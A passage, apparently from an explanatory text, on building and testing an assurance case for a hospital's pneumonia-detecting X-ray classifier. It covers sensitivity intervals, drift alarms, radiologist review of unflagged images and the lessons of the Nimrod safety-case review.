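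| 5. The hospital will notice a fall in performance | Staff rerun the 300 cases after every software update | Staff hear about every change that matters | A drift alarm tracks the share of X-rays flagged |

The evidence supports the first claim well. The classifier flagged 276 of 300 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 88% to 95%, all above the target. The evidence for the third claim is incomplete because the interval for outpatients is about 83% to 94%, so the true figure could be below 85%. The hospital could start with ward patients only while it collects more outpatient cases. If the classifier still flagged 90% of them, about 200 cases would be enough to raise the lower limit to the target.

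The hospital should also decide in advance what rejection rate, in the quality check in the second row, would make it stop using the software. If the check rejects 5% of images, it adds 100 X-rays a month to the radiologists' urgent queue. If a faulty machine raises the rate to 30%, it adds 600, and the urgent queue is no longer much use.

Rerunning old X-rays provides only part of the evidence for the fifth claim. It tests a new version of the classifier but can't test a new X-ray machine, because the stored images came from the old one. To check a new machine, the hospital needs the drift alarm and some newly diagnosed images.

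The alarm detects only some failures. Suppose the classifier detects 92% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of X-rays without pneumonia. It flags about 14% of all X-rays, and in a normal week of 500 X-rays the share varies between about 11% and 17%. If a new machine raises the false positive rate to 15%, the share rises to 19% and the alarm goes off. If sensitivity instead falls to 72%, the share drops only to 13%, which is within the normal range.

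In this hospital, the radiologists can detect that second failure because they also read the unflagged X-rays. They would normally find about 8 pneumonias a month among them, and about 28 after the fall in sensitivity. A hospital that let the software clear X-rays without human reading would lose both this count and the safeguard behind the first claim, so it would need a different assurance case with much stronger evidence. Radiologists who read every X-ray may still look less carefully at those the software didn't flag. To check, the hospital could hide the software's result for a random sample and compare the readings.

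An assurance case can also turn into a search for reassuring evidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and missed dangers that a careful analysis should have revealed. A hospital that has already paid for its software could make the same mistake.

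The hospital can guard against this by asking someone who had no part in choosing the product to try to disprove each claim. For the third claim, that person could swap the left-right markers between X-rays, as DeGrave and colleagues did, and check whether the results change. For the fourth, they could look up how long unflagged X-rays waited during the last flu season.
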